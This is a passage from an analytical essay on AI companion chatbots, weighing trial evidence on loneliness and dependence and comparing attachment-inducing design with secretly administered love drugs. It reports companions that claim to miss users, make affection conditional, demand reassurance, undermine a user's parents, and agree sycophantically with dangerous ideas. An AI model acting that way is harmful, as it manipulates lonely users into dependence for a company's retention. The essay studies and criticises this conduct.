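The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial of about the same length and found that design had much less effect. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the first version of the paper, they reported some small differences, including that people who used text became more dependent than those who heard the engaging voice. In a later revision, they found that none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

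Participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with others. This could mean that long use is harmful or that people who were already struggling used it more. Design may still have mattered indirectly, since participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day and those with text averaged 4.4.

Several differences could explain why Kirk and colleagues found an effect and Fang and colleagues did not. Kirk's team compared very warm chatbots with very cold ones, whereas every version in Fang's MIT and OpenAI trial was recognisably ChatGPT. Kirk's team also had about 800 people on each side of the main comparison, while Fang's had roughly 330 in each voice or text condition. Their measures also differed, and feeling a little sad on a Friday requires much less attachment than scoring highly on the emotional dependence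 scale in Fang's trial, where participants averaged only about 1.5 out of 5 after the first week.

A smaller trial supports this last explanation. According to a summary by Guingrich and Graziano, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 people who were asked to use a chatbot socially and emotionally for five weeks with 60 who carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI but not more dependent on it.

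Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran the trial that is hardest to reconcile with fears that companion chatbots are addictive. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of respondents in the games group had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting.

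The result is good evidence that most people who try a companion app at a researcher's request do not get hooked. It is weaker evidence about attachment, because people can use something regularly without being attached to it, like the lunchtime chatbot user or someone who does a crossword every morning but wouldn't mind a different one. Averages can also hide the few people who matter most here. Of the 65 Replika users who answered the follow-up, 6 were still using it, and the trial was too small to show whether those 6 had formed a strong bond.

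### Relief now and loneliness later

Kirk and colleagues did not find that attachment to an AI made people's lives better, which would have answered most objections to designs that encourage it. After four weeks, people with warm chatbots had the same emotional health as people with cold ones, and their social health did not differ significantly. Warm chatbots improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

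Kirk and colleagues also found that people who had discussed policy for a month were in better emotional health than people who had a single session, while those who had discussed personal matters for a month were about the same as the single-session group. So people who had personal conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations, without being directly harmed. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

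Other researchers have found clear short-term benefits. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured people's loneliness before and after a 15-minute session with an AI companion each day for a week. In his later review, De Freitas reports that the companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger and better than watching YouTube. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. The relief came back each day but did not build up over the week.

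In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues assigned 296 first-year university students to spend two weeks texting a student they did not know, chatting with a supportive AI companion called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam's messages were more empathetic than the students', and chatting with Sam left people in a less negative mood than journaling did, but it reduced loneliness no more.

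Li suspects that the students benefited from giving support as well as getting it. De Freitas points out that the pairs had first met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats. The memory results from Kirk's trial make poor memory a less likely explanation. The in-person meeting is a more serious concern, since the students were getting to know someone they might see again on campus.

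Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group found the conversations pleasant but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

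In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for 14 days and 319 for one day. The 14-day group felt less lonely and socialised more than the one-day group. Participants knew they were giving up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see people. Even so, adding AI conversations increased loneliness and removing AI reduced it, as one would expect if AI use contributed to loneliness.

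### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared AI with. A lonely person may well feel better after talking to a chatbot than after watching YouTube, but still end up worse off than if they had called a friend. The French control group went on with their normal lives, including time with friends. In Kirk's main trial everyone talked to an AI, so comparing warm and cold chatbots would not show whether both made people a little lonelier.

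Study length and the way loneliness is measured also matter. De Freitas and his colleagues asked how lonely people felt just before and after a session, while Li's team gave students a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and again after two weeks. Both results can be true, because a session may relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over the longer term. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) surveyed 467 people who used AI socially and found a similar split. People with closer bonds were much more likely to feel cared for in the relationship, but closeness was only weakly related to their general loneliness.

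Some trials were also too small to be conclusive. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness or social health, but only 155 people completed their trial, so it could easily have missed an effect that would show up among 12,000.

The effects may also depend on who is using the AI. First-year students have plenty of potential friends nearby, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, thinks a companion could be more valuable to isolated people such as older adults. In a New York pilot that Osmonbekov mentions, nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot and became less lonely. The French trial casts doubt on whether daily AI conversations help the average adult, but it does not rule out a benefit for people who already have nobody to eat with.

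### Heavy users and minors

The people most at risk are largely missing from the trials. Kirk's participants talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Most participants in that trial had never used a companion chatbot. Few of them can have formed the kind of bond that leads people to grieve when a company changes its product.

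In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it, and that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. An average over all users could therefore look harmless while a few people became seriously dependent.

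Longer-term studies of existing users give some reason for concern, but they cannot separate cause from effect. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later. Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, mostly because those users spent less time with people in person. These associations were small, and nearly two thirds of the original group did not take part in the second survey. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, by Folk and Dunn, which suggests that loneliness leads people to seek company from chatbots and that doing so makes them lonelier.

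Dependence and harm also need separate measures. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) examined conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI. At least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, appeared in 63% of the conversations, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. These figures would miss any harm that people never mentioned to the chatbot, and people who donate their chats may not be typical users.

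There is even less evidence on children. The trials recruited adults or university students, so nobody knows whether a warm chatbot has a larger effect on a 14-year-old than the six-point effect Kirk and colleagues found in adults. There are reasons to think it might. De Freitas notes that adolescents become socially sensitive before they can fully control their impulses, and a third of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation.

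Researchers could hardly justify assigning children to months of intense conversation with a chatbot built to make them attached. But they could study young people and heavy users who already have an AI companion. They could offer these users a version with less flattery or less simulated feeling, choose at random who gets it first, and see whether they become less dependent or just miss the old version.

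## Whether the arguments about drugs apply to product design

A company can make people somewhat more attached to a chatbot by making it warmer, at least up to a point, as Kirk and colleagues showed. Earp and Savulescu want the law to treat anyone who did this with a drug, and without informed consent, as it treats people who spike drinks. If the two acts are alike in the ways that matter, companies that design for attachment need informed consent too. The argument runs:

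1. It is wrong to induce attachment in someone with a drug without their informed consent.
2. Some product design shares the features that make this wrong.
3. Whether attachment comes about through chemistry or through conversation makes no moral difference in itself.
4. So it is wrong to induce attachment through such design without informed consent.

Philosophers have published the ideas behind this argument, but nobody appears to have combined them into an analogy with chatbots. Earp and Savulescu have not endorsed the argument's conclusion.

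### The closest published discussion

Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021), in *The Technological Future of Love*, come closest to applying the arguments about drugs to product design. They discuss love drugs alongside relationship-tracking apps and robots or avatars that people might take as romantic partners, but raise a separate concern about each. Tracking apps may draw a couple's attention to what is easy to count, such as texts and gifts. Love drugs may encourage people to value love as a means to health or long life rather than for its own sake. Artificial partners may lead people to judge love by outward behaviour and forget the feelings that are supposed to be behind it. Nyholm, Danaher and Earp never use objections to love drugs as grounds for objecting to artificial partners.

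They do draw one parallel, which is favourable. Someone who could build an artificial lover, or take a drug to redirect their desires, would have more choice about whom they love and how. That might make love fit better with personal autonomy, although they expect many people to find such control abhorrent. In both examples, the person who loves also controls the technology. The company has much of the control over a companion app, so we cannot use the parallel to decide what companies may do.

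The three philosophers wrote before ChatGPT existed and say little about companies, but they suggest avoiding situations where most users understand neither how a technology works nor the business model behind it. They also think risky technologies usually need better design, and that governments should ban them only as a last resort.

### What is wrong with drugging someone

Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to secretly give someone a love drug, but whether the same objection applies to chatbots depends on why it is wrong. If the only problem were that the drug enters the person's body, the objection would not apply. The law tends to justify medical consent as protection of the patient's body, and Douglas and Forsberg (2021) quote legal statements that do so. They also describe a proposal by the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel for a parallel right that would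 protect the mind.

In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas uses two imaginary prisons to show that intrusion on the body is only part of the wrong. In one, the superintendent announces that she will release a visible, harmless spray that reduces prisoners' aggression by altering their brain activity. In the other, an equally harmless spray makes prisoners with a virus less infectious. Both sprays enter the body and prevent a similar amount of harm. Douglas expects most people to object more to the calming spray, and the obvious explanation is that it changes what the prisoners want.

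Suppose a man secretly puts a vitamin in one woman's drink and a love drug in another's. He deceives both women and intrudes on both their bodies, but he wrongs the second much more because he also interferes with whom she loves. Someone could in principle commit that additional wrong without using a chemical.

Some bioethicists, including Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel, doubt that anyone needs a separate right over the mind, because they think more familiar rights and wrongs already cover these cases. Aas responds to them in *In defence of mental integrity*. For chatbots, the most obvious familiar wrong would be deception, but that can't explain what is wrong with the calming spray, which the superintendent announced in advance. The objection to the spray also doesn't seem to depend on the prisoners' captivity, since Douglas thinks people would feel much the same about a spray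 in a university or a company.

### Whether the means matter

The philosopher Neil Levy proposed a "parity principle" in 2007. *Moral Enhancement* (Focquaert and Schermer, 2015) quotes a version in which people should treat internal and external interventions alike unless they can identify an ethically relevant difference. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks drugs are special. In a talk at Oxford, Levy defended a stronger version, in which only an intervention's effect on the person matters, not the means.

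*Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects a version of the principle that assumes people's minds literally extend into their notebooks and devices. The argument about chatbots doesn't need that assumption, because the attachment is in the user's own mind on any view.

Bublitz and Merkel defend a distinction between direct and indirect interventions. A direct intervention, such as a drug, reaches the brain by a route other than the senses. An indirect one comes through the senses, and the person's own psychology processes it. They argue that people have less control over what a direct intervention produces in them, and that the result is less likely to reflect who they are. One of their examples is secretly spraying someone with oxytocin. They contrast this with designing a shop to affect customers' minds, which is a legally protected freedom. The law has to weigh that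 freedom against the customers' interest in being left alone, but there is normally no such freedom to spray people with hormones.

Levy replies that an intervention can work through someone's psychology and still leave them with as little control as a direct one would, and that some direct interventions are morally unproblematic. He adds that indirect influences currently threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb. For technologies meant to improve people's morals, Danaher's *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement* reverses the usual ranking of direct and indirect interventions.

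The distinction is harder to defend in Douglas's third prison example, in which the superintendent paints the corridors a soothing green and the colour subconsciously reduces aggression. Many people would see nothing wrong with that. Yet the paint gives prisoners no more reason to be calm than the spray does, and prisoners can see both. Anyone who accepts the paint therefore has trouble saying what is wrong with the way the spray affects the mind.

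One could conclude that the spray is less bad than it looks, or that some influences through the senses are worse than they look. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a right against some actions that change people's mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Brain interventions without consent are the clearest violations, but he also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised rewards in some computer games. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a right to form attitudes in the light of reasons, which would protect people against all "nonrational" interventions. On either view, a company cannot defend a design merely by saying that it works through a screen.

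### Which side a chatbot is on

A chatbot is an indirect influence by Bublitz and Merkel's definition. Users can read, understand and dispute its words, which they cannot do with a hormone. This advantage is the best reason to doubt the analogy between drugs and product design.

But people can understand a sentence and still respond to it in a way that has little to do with reasons. Suppose a companion tells a user that it missed him. If it had, he would have a reason to feel close to it. If he believes the software feels nothing, he doesn't have that reason, but he may feel close to it anyway. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a similar tension in users who know a chatbot is a program and still attribute intentions to it. By contrast, a woman who grows fond of a chatbot because it patiently explained her diagnosis over many evenings is responding to something it really did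 for her. The same product could influence people in both ways, so it makes more sense to judge its features individually than to classify the whole product.

Douglas also discusses an argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow says a teacher must be able to justify a lesson with reasons the pupil should accept, and a good enough objection from the pupil could change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters another person's brain, by contrast, is working on an object. A company could treat users much as Sparrow says the brain-alterer does, even if its chatbot seems more like the teacher because it talks with them. Suppose the company tested five levels of affection and chose the one that kept the most subscribers. A user could argue with the chatbot all night without affecting that decision or even learning of it.

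Focquaert and Schermer think the distinction between direct and indirect means matters only to the extent that it matches the distinction between passive and active change. Active change takes effort from the person, as cognitive behavioural therapy does, while passive change happens by itself, as when implanted electrodes stop a Parkinson's tremor. Some cases fall in between, such as neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their own brain activity by watching it on a display.

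Focquaert and Schermer prefer active methods because these give people more chances to change their minds. A woman in therapy for her temper may notice that she is losing a spontaneity she values, and stop. With passive methods, people may not notice that they have changed. Focquaert and Schermer describe a 62-year-old man who became manic after surgeons implanted electrodes to treat his Parkinson's disease. He bought several houses with borrowed money and denied that he had changed. He admitted it only when the stimulation was off.

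A patient in therapy is working towards the change, while a companion user is usually just trying to have a conversation. Talking to a companion takes effort, since the user has to write half the conversation, but the attachment develops without any further effort. The change is gradual, which leaves time to reflect, but that only helps users who notice the change.

People can take a love drug and still play an active part in how their feelings change. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* quotes Earp and his co-authors as wanting drugs to have a "facilitating, rather than determining role" in moral learning. John and Lisa, who take oxytocin while working on their marriage with a counsellor, seem to be using it in that way. They have more say in what happens to their feelings than someone who becomes attached to an app without meaning to. The means of changing someone's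 feelings matter because they affect how well the person can notice the change, assess it and refuse it, and a chatbot can make all three difficult.

### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases, none of them from the literature, help to show which features of drugging someone are also present in product design.

- **The couple.** Nadia and Tom ask a doctor for a drug to revive their attachment, and they take it together.
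- **The spiked drink.** Carl puts the drug in Mina's drink so that she will become attached to him.
- **The seller's drug.** A café owner adds a drug to her coffee that makes regular customers attached to her. The coffee is good, and small print on the menu mentions the drug.
- **The companion app.** Leo, a widower, subscribes to an AI companion because he wants company. Its maker has it claim to miss him, because attached subscribers stay longer.

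| | Couple | Spiked drink | Seller's drug | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who administers it | The couple, with a doctor | Carl | The café owner | The company, whenever Leo opens the app |
| Who benefits | Both partners | Carl | The owner, perhaps the customers | The company, perhaps Leo |
| Whom the person loves | Their partner | Carl | The owner | A persona that the company controls |
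| What they know beforehand | The purpose and the risks | Nothing | Little, unless they read the small print | That the app offers company, but not why it claims to miss him |
| How easily they can stop | They can stop the drug and stay together | Mina cannot undo the dose | They can go elsewhere, but will miss the owner | Leo can cancel, but loses his companion |

The companion app is most like the seller's drug. Leo chose the product, wants what it offers and may be better off with it. Knox and colleagues say companions may improve users' emotional wellbeing and relationships with other people, and give them more autonomy. The café's customers also get something they want. In both cases, though, whoever controls the dose earns money from the attachment, while Nadia and Tom's doctor has no financial interest in whether they love each other.

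Unlike any of the three drugs, Leo's companion app is also the object of the attachment it produces, so he cannot get away from its influence without giving it up. Nadia can stop taking a love drug and still have Tom, because the drug is separate from him.

Some companions also make leaving harder. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that told them they were needed and made love conditional on how much they put into the relationship. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. When another participant's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion said her parents might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. These are users' own accounts, so they are good evidence that some companions do this, but not of how often.

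*Frictionless Love* (2026) looks for signs of addiction, including anxiety after quitting and inability to quit, in 8,207 interactions with AI companions. The researchers inferred these signs from users' Reddit posts and did not diagnose anyone. Their framework also counts attachment to the chatbot as a sign of addiction, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing attachment from addiction. One user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was then "blushing and squirming" at work, which is also how people behave when they have just fallen in love with another person.

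### Charm, pets and novels

People become attached to charming acquaintances, puppies and novels without giving informed consent. If creating attachment without informed consent were always wrong, it would be wrong for a host to charm dinner guests without first getting their consent. Defenders of a right over the mind face the same difficulty. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the most important objection to such a right is that it would imply that mundane and widely accepted influences, including some standard marketing, are wrong.

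The objection is right that inducing attachment is often fine, so the analogy can only apply to design that resembles the drug in more than its result. Most charm doesn't resemble it in any other way. For example, a host who is warm because he likes his guests gives them fairly good evidence of how he will treat them later. Hardly anyone defends charm that is only a technique, such as that of a swindler who courts lonely people for their savings.

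Puppies are a harder case, because people would probably find them adorable even without good reason. But a puppy does need its owner, and the breeder cannot adjust its whimper every month based on which owners are losing interest. Readers of novels know that the author is trying to move them, and the book ends. A writer who ends every instalment on a cliffhanger is more like the app's maker, but he writes the same instalment for everyone, and it cannot reply to a reader who is having a bad night.

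Good friends adapt to each other all the time, so adapting to someone is not wrong in itself. It becomes wrong when a company adapts its product to produce a strong attachment whether or not the product gives the user good reason for one. This can be wrong even without a profit motive. Douglas's examples include a well-meaning barista who laces a dieting customer's drinks with an appetite suppressant, and most people would object to that as well. But profit makes a company more likely to do such a thing, and to continue when users are worse off. Whether these designs also count as manipulation depends on which theory of manipulation is correct.

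### Which parts of the drug debate transfer

The requirement of informed consent also applies to designs that produce a strong attachment in this way. So does Savulescu and Sandberg's warning that a bond can be bad for someone who has agreed to it, as Joan's would be if Peter isolated her. A companion that belittles a user's parents raises a similar concern. Earp and colleagues discuss a worry that medicalising love will lead people to see themselves as "objects that can be fixed" and forget that reasons can influence them. This worry applies here too, because a company that studies users' attachment only to increase it already sees them in much this way.

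The argument from marital autonomy does not apply to AI companions, because it relies on both partners being able to agree to the change. As far as anyone knows, Leo's companion cannot agree in that sense, and the company, which can, is not his partner. The argument from higher-order desires applies only to some users. Stella wants to feel attracted to Mario again, but Leo wanted company and may never have wanted to become attached. The argument would apply to a user who chose a companion in order to become attached, much as it does to Stella.

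John and Lisa also have a counsellor to supervise them, a medical safeguard that most users of a companion app lack. Companies could choose to build some equivalent.

The experiments on voles and oxytocin are not evidence about chatbots. The size of the effect also matters more for a chatbot than for a drug. Secretly giving someone even a weak love drug is wrong because it intrudes on their body. A chatbot doesn't intrude on the body, so the case against it depends on how much it changes the user's mind. Kirk and colleagues found modest average effects, so the comparison with drugging people is weak for a slightly warm general assistant. It is stronger for a companion that someone talks to for hours and that claims to need them.

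## Whether an engineered bond is worth having

Nyholm (2015), in *Love Troubles*, argued that an attachment that depends on a love drug is less desirable than the love people want. His objection doesn't rest on harm or missing consent, so it applies even to a couple who take the drug freely and understand all its risks. Something like it could also apply to a user who knowingly chose an AI companion and is happy with it.

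### Nyholm's argument

Savulescu and his colleagues mostly praised love for what it brings, such as health, happiness and a longer life. Nyholm pointed out that people also want love for its own sake, and asked whether a drug could give them that. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People want love for its own sake.
2. Part of what they want is a partner with a lasting disposition to care about them, and they want this disposition to arise from who they are.
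3. If the partner's attachment depends on a drug, it arises from the drug and not just from who they are.
4. So attachment that depends on a drug is less desirable than the love people want.

To support the second step, Nyholm imagines two women who each learn something about their husband. One thought her husband loved her without help, but learns that he has needed a drug all along to stay attached to her. The other thought her husband needed the drug, but learns that he has never taken it. Nyholm expects the first to be disappointed and the second to be pleased. He thinks this is because being loved confirms that we are lovable, meaning able to inspire devotion.

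The first woman might be just as hurt to learn that her husband had needed weekly counselling to go on loving her. If so, it bothers her that he needed help, and it matters little that the help was chemical.

Earp and colleagues doubt the first step of Nyholm's argument. Citing the historian Stephanie Coontz, they point out that medieval Europeans thought lovesickness was a kind of insanity, and that people in ancient India considered falling in love before marriage antisocial. Nyholm accepts that values change, and says he is describing what people want from love now. That is enough for his argument, since these are the people who might take the drugs.

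### How much a drug may contribute

The philosopher Hichem Naar attacked the third step. He said the beloved has to be part of the explanation for the partner's attachment, but not all of it, because nothing has only one cause. *Taking the love pill* (Spreeuwenberg, 2019) quotes his list of other things that help love along, including lighting, room temperature, background music and romantic weekends. Many relationships would never have started without some of these. Naar would not want his partner to have to keep taking a drug that directly filled her with joy whenever she saw him. He is more open to one that put her in the mood to listen to his stories.

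Spreeuwenberg thinks Naar and Nyholm have different drugs in mind. Wine may make a man readier to love someone, but it doesn't make him love Anna rather than Beth. She notes that in some versions of the myth, Cupid needs two arrows, one to fill a person with longing and another to hit the person they will long for. She doesn't object to a drug that works like the first arrow, such as the Prozac Jack takes for his depression. But she thinks a drug that also fixes love on a particular person is undesirable, perhaps because it takes away the freedom to commit oneself.

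In practice, however, people can direct a general drug's effects toward a particular partner. Savulescu and Sandberg would do this by giving the drug to couples while they are in close contact.

Emma Gordon, in a 2023 book on human enhancement, accused Nyholm of confusing what causes love with what love consists in. If Partick Thistle beat Motherwell at football, scoring more goals is what makes them the winners, even though a good breakfast, hard training or performance-enhancing drugs may have helped them score. In the same way, a man could love his wife for who she is even though a drug helped cause his love.

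Nyholm (2024), in *More love troubles*, replied with his own Cupid story. Cupid shoots a passer-by, who immediately begins to value a nearby stranger, sincerely and for the stranger's own sake. The stranger would probably prefer to be loved by someone who had taken the time to get to know them. So the cause of love can matter even when there is nothing wrong with the way the person loves. Nyholm added that attachment is brittle if it would collapse without a drug.

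Nyholm's story answers Gordon well, but it is an extreme case because the stranger contributes nothing except being nearby. Gordon agrees that love falls short if a drug is the main reason for it, and Nyholm agrees that a relationship merely boosted by a drug might be nearly as valuable as one that never needed it. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what it means to love someone "in virtue of" who they are.

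### The identity test

In *Love and Cause*, Mikalonytė, Savulescu and Earp (2026) base a test on this common ground. They argue that an enhancement makes love less desirable only if it substantially replaces the beloved's identity as a cause of the lover's disposition to care. An enhancement passes if it removes a psychological obstacle to seeing the beloved as they really are, without adding a significant inauthentic cause of love.

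Suppose Stella is too exhausted to notice the things she once loved in Mario. If a drug relieves her exhaustion and she notices them again, Mario is still the cause of her love. He isn't the cause if the drug would have made her dote on anyone sitting opposite her.

The word "substantially" leaves a lot to judgement, since nobody can measure how much of a person's love comes from a drug. A rough check is to ask whether the person would have felt the same love for someone else in the beloved's place. With an AI companion, we can apply this check to both the user's attachment and the affection the AI shows.

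### Whether the user's attachment responds to what the AI is

Every AI companion seems at first to pass the test. Leo, the widower with the companion app, has taken no drug. He is attached to his companion because of its warmth, jokes and attention to him, which are all features of the companion.

But this makes the test too easy to pass. With Stella, we can compare what the drug contributes with what Mario contributes. A persona designed to be loved has no identity apart from the features that induce the love, so we have nothing to compare those features with. If we count them as its identity, even the most cynical design passes. If we don't, the persona has no identity left that could play any role.

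One solution is to define the AI's identity by what it actually does, excluding feelings it only appears to have. A woman who loves a man for a war record he invented is not responding to who he is. Similarly, Leo's attachment passes the test if it rests on his companion's jokes, but not if it rests on feelings the companion doesn't have.

It also matters why the persona has its features. A man may love his wife because she is funny, but she would be funny without him. When a company keeps whichever version of a persona retains the most subscribers, the persona has its features because they keep users attached. If users started to prefer a companion that sulked, the company would have a reason to make it sulk.

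A bond can be worth having even if one party was shaped to be loved, as dogs were when people bred them for friendliness. But a dog also has fears, appetites and bad days that are no use to anyone, and its owner has to live with them. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue that an AI persona is different because human purposes shape its whole character. That is a little too strong, since language models often have quirks that their developers never planned. A user who is fond of those quirks may be responding to something closer to an identity, although the company can later train them away.

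Spreeuwenberg's distinction also applies to chatbots. One that helps a shy teenager practise conversation works like Cupid's first arrow, because it may make him readier to befriend anyone. A companion that says it misses him works like both arrows, because the company also designed it to attach him to its own product.

### Whether the AI's affection responds to who the user is

In the film *Her*, which Nyholm and colleagues discuss, Theodore falls in love with an operating system. He is badly disappointed to learn that it has similar relationships with thousands of other people, because he had hoped he was special to it.

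Users of AI companions have reason to share his disappointment. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in 2023 and kept a journal. Users chose the type of relationship in the settings and had to pay if they wanted a girlfriend or a wife instead of a friend. One chatbot declared its love for the researcher. Another agreed so vehemently with ideas the researcher considered preposterous and dangerous that the researcher briefly wondered whether it was being sarcastic. If a companion will approve of users whatever they say, its approval doesn't confirm that they are lovable. Three journals from 2023 are weak evidence about current products, but companies still have a commercial reason to make companions that express approval of every customer.

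The details of an AI's affection depend on the user. Leo's companion might remember his wife's name and pick up on his dry sense of humour. But another subscriber in his place would get just as much affection, with different details.

Parents, too, would have loved whichever child they had, and nobody thinks less of their love for that. Their love is so valuable because they are now committed to this child and will give things up for its sake. An AI companion gives up nothing when it talks with a user all night, and the company that runs it can end the relationship at any time. So its lack of commitment seems a more serious defect than its lack of selectiveness.

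Nyholm and Frank, in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, conclude that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve. They consider whether a robot could be a good match for someone, value that person as an individual and make a steadfast commitment. Being a good match is the easiest for a product that customers can design to their own taste. But *Online dating and love robots* warns that people who expect a partner to arrive ready-made may neglect the way love develops within a relationship.

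### Whether one can be a friend to an AI

Most sceptics say that an AI cannot be someone's friend because it doesn't care about them. Lott and Hasselberger accept this, but argue that a person also cannot sensibly be a friend to an AI. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, which makes sense only if the other has a good of its own. A camel has one, since eating and drinking serve the camel's own life whether or not anyone rides it. Oil changes are good for a car only because people want cars to run. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are like cars in this respect.

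A user might object that she cares about the character, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger reply that the character is a tool too, because its makers designed it to serve other people's needs. Their example is Lamentbot, an imaginary chatbot that helps train therapists by playing a person in despair. Even the character's misery serves that purpose, so if a virus made the character cheerful, Lamentbot would be broken rather than cured.

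But something made for a purpose can still have a good of its own. Parents sometimes conceive a child partly to provide a donor for a sick sibling, and that child's life still matters for its own sake. An AI system that could suffer would also matter for its own sake. Lott and Hasselberger's argument therefore depends on the software containing nothing that can fare well or badly. They limit their claim to current AI systems.

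If they are right about those systems, caregiving capture is worse than it first appears. A user who stays up late to reassure a companion loses sleep without making anything better off. The user also misses the benefit that Li suspects people get from supporting someone else.

### Whether one-sided bonds can still be valuable

Monti and colleagues go further and argue that products like Replika risk dehumanising their users. They mean that the products may damage people's sense of their own worth as human beings by inviting or demanding emotional engagement that software by its nature can't return. The three researchers' journals don't establish this. All three knew how the software worked, and one found the conversation so unconvincing that it felt "stupid".

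One-sidedness also cannot be the whole problem. A man who sits every day with a wife who has advanced dementia may get nothing back, and most people would see his devotion as deeply human. The objection is more convincing when directed at a company that has its product ask for care the product cannot use.

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher (2019) defends a much more favourable view. Aristotle distinguished friendships based on pleasure or usefulness from the best kind, in which friends value each other's character. In an earlier article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher set out the objection that robots cannot meet this ideal, which requires mutuality, authenticity and equality. He also observed that lesser friendships require much less, since a tennis partner could lie about his job and family without spoiling the games.

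Danaher argues that robots can plausibly meet even the higher ideal. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, he thinks consistent behaviour is the only evidence we have that our human friends care about us, so it would be arbitrary to demand more of a robot. But the strength of that evidence depends on what produces the behaviour. A salesman's friendliness is weaker evidence that he likes us once we know he works on commission. When developers have trained a model to please users, its affectionate replies show that the training worked, and they would look the same whether or not the model cared.

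Danaher's fallback position is easier to accept. He says that even if robots cannot be friends in the fullest sense, they can fill other valuable roles and complement friendships between people. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, similarly calls some bonds with robots "quasi-friendships", which seem to be friendships but are not. Lott and Hasselberger don't deny that companions may benefit some people, though they expect the benefits to be limited. Whether an AI companion complements other friendships or takes time away from them is an empirical question, and the French trial suggests it can take time away.

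### Love for fictional characters

People also have strong feelings about fictional characters, who cannot return them. A reader who cries when a character dies feels real sadness, but she doesn't think she could have saved anyone. Lott and Hasselberger consider the suggestion that users love their AI companions in this way. They reply that what is good for a character is also fictional, so caring about a character still falls short of friendship. That seems right, but a bond that falls short of friendship can still be worth having.

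The comparison also makes it less troubling that a designed persona has no independent identity. Jane Austen invented Elizabeth Bennet, who has no identity apart from the features Austen gave her. Readers who love her are not making a mistake, and few would say their love is worthless. If a user's bond with a companion is like this, the companion's lack of an independent identity doesn't make the bond worthless either.

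However, a bond with an AI companion differs in important ways from a reader's attachment to a character like Elizabeth Bennet. She never tells readers that she loves them, and nobody can change her personality overnight. Readers don't usually rely on her for comfort in a crisis or feel guilty about leaving her alone. The more a companion encourages such reliance or guilt, the less the value of fiction can justify the bond.

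### Less valuable is not the same as wrong

A bond can be less valuable than friendship without anyone wronging the person who has it. A retired teacher might know how her AI companion works and enjoy it as she would a long-running radio serial. Her bond may fail the identity test in both directions, but that alone does not mean the company has wronged her, just as publishers do not wrong people by selling them forgettable novels.

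Creating a bond can wrong someone even when the bond is worth having. Suppose the drug that Carl put in Mina's drink only made her less shy. She got to know him and came to love him for who he is. Her love passes the identity test, but Carl still wronged her by drugging her.

The value of the bond matters morally if a company sells one kind of bond as another. Replika's website has promised a "companion who cares". A customer who believes this may be deceived into paying for affection and get only the appearance of it.

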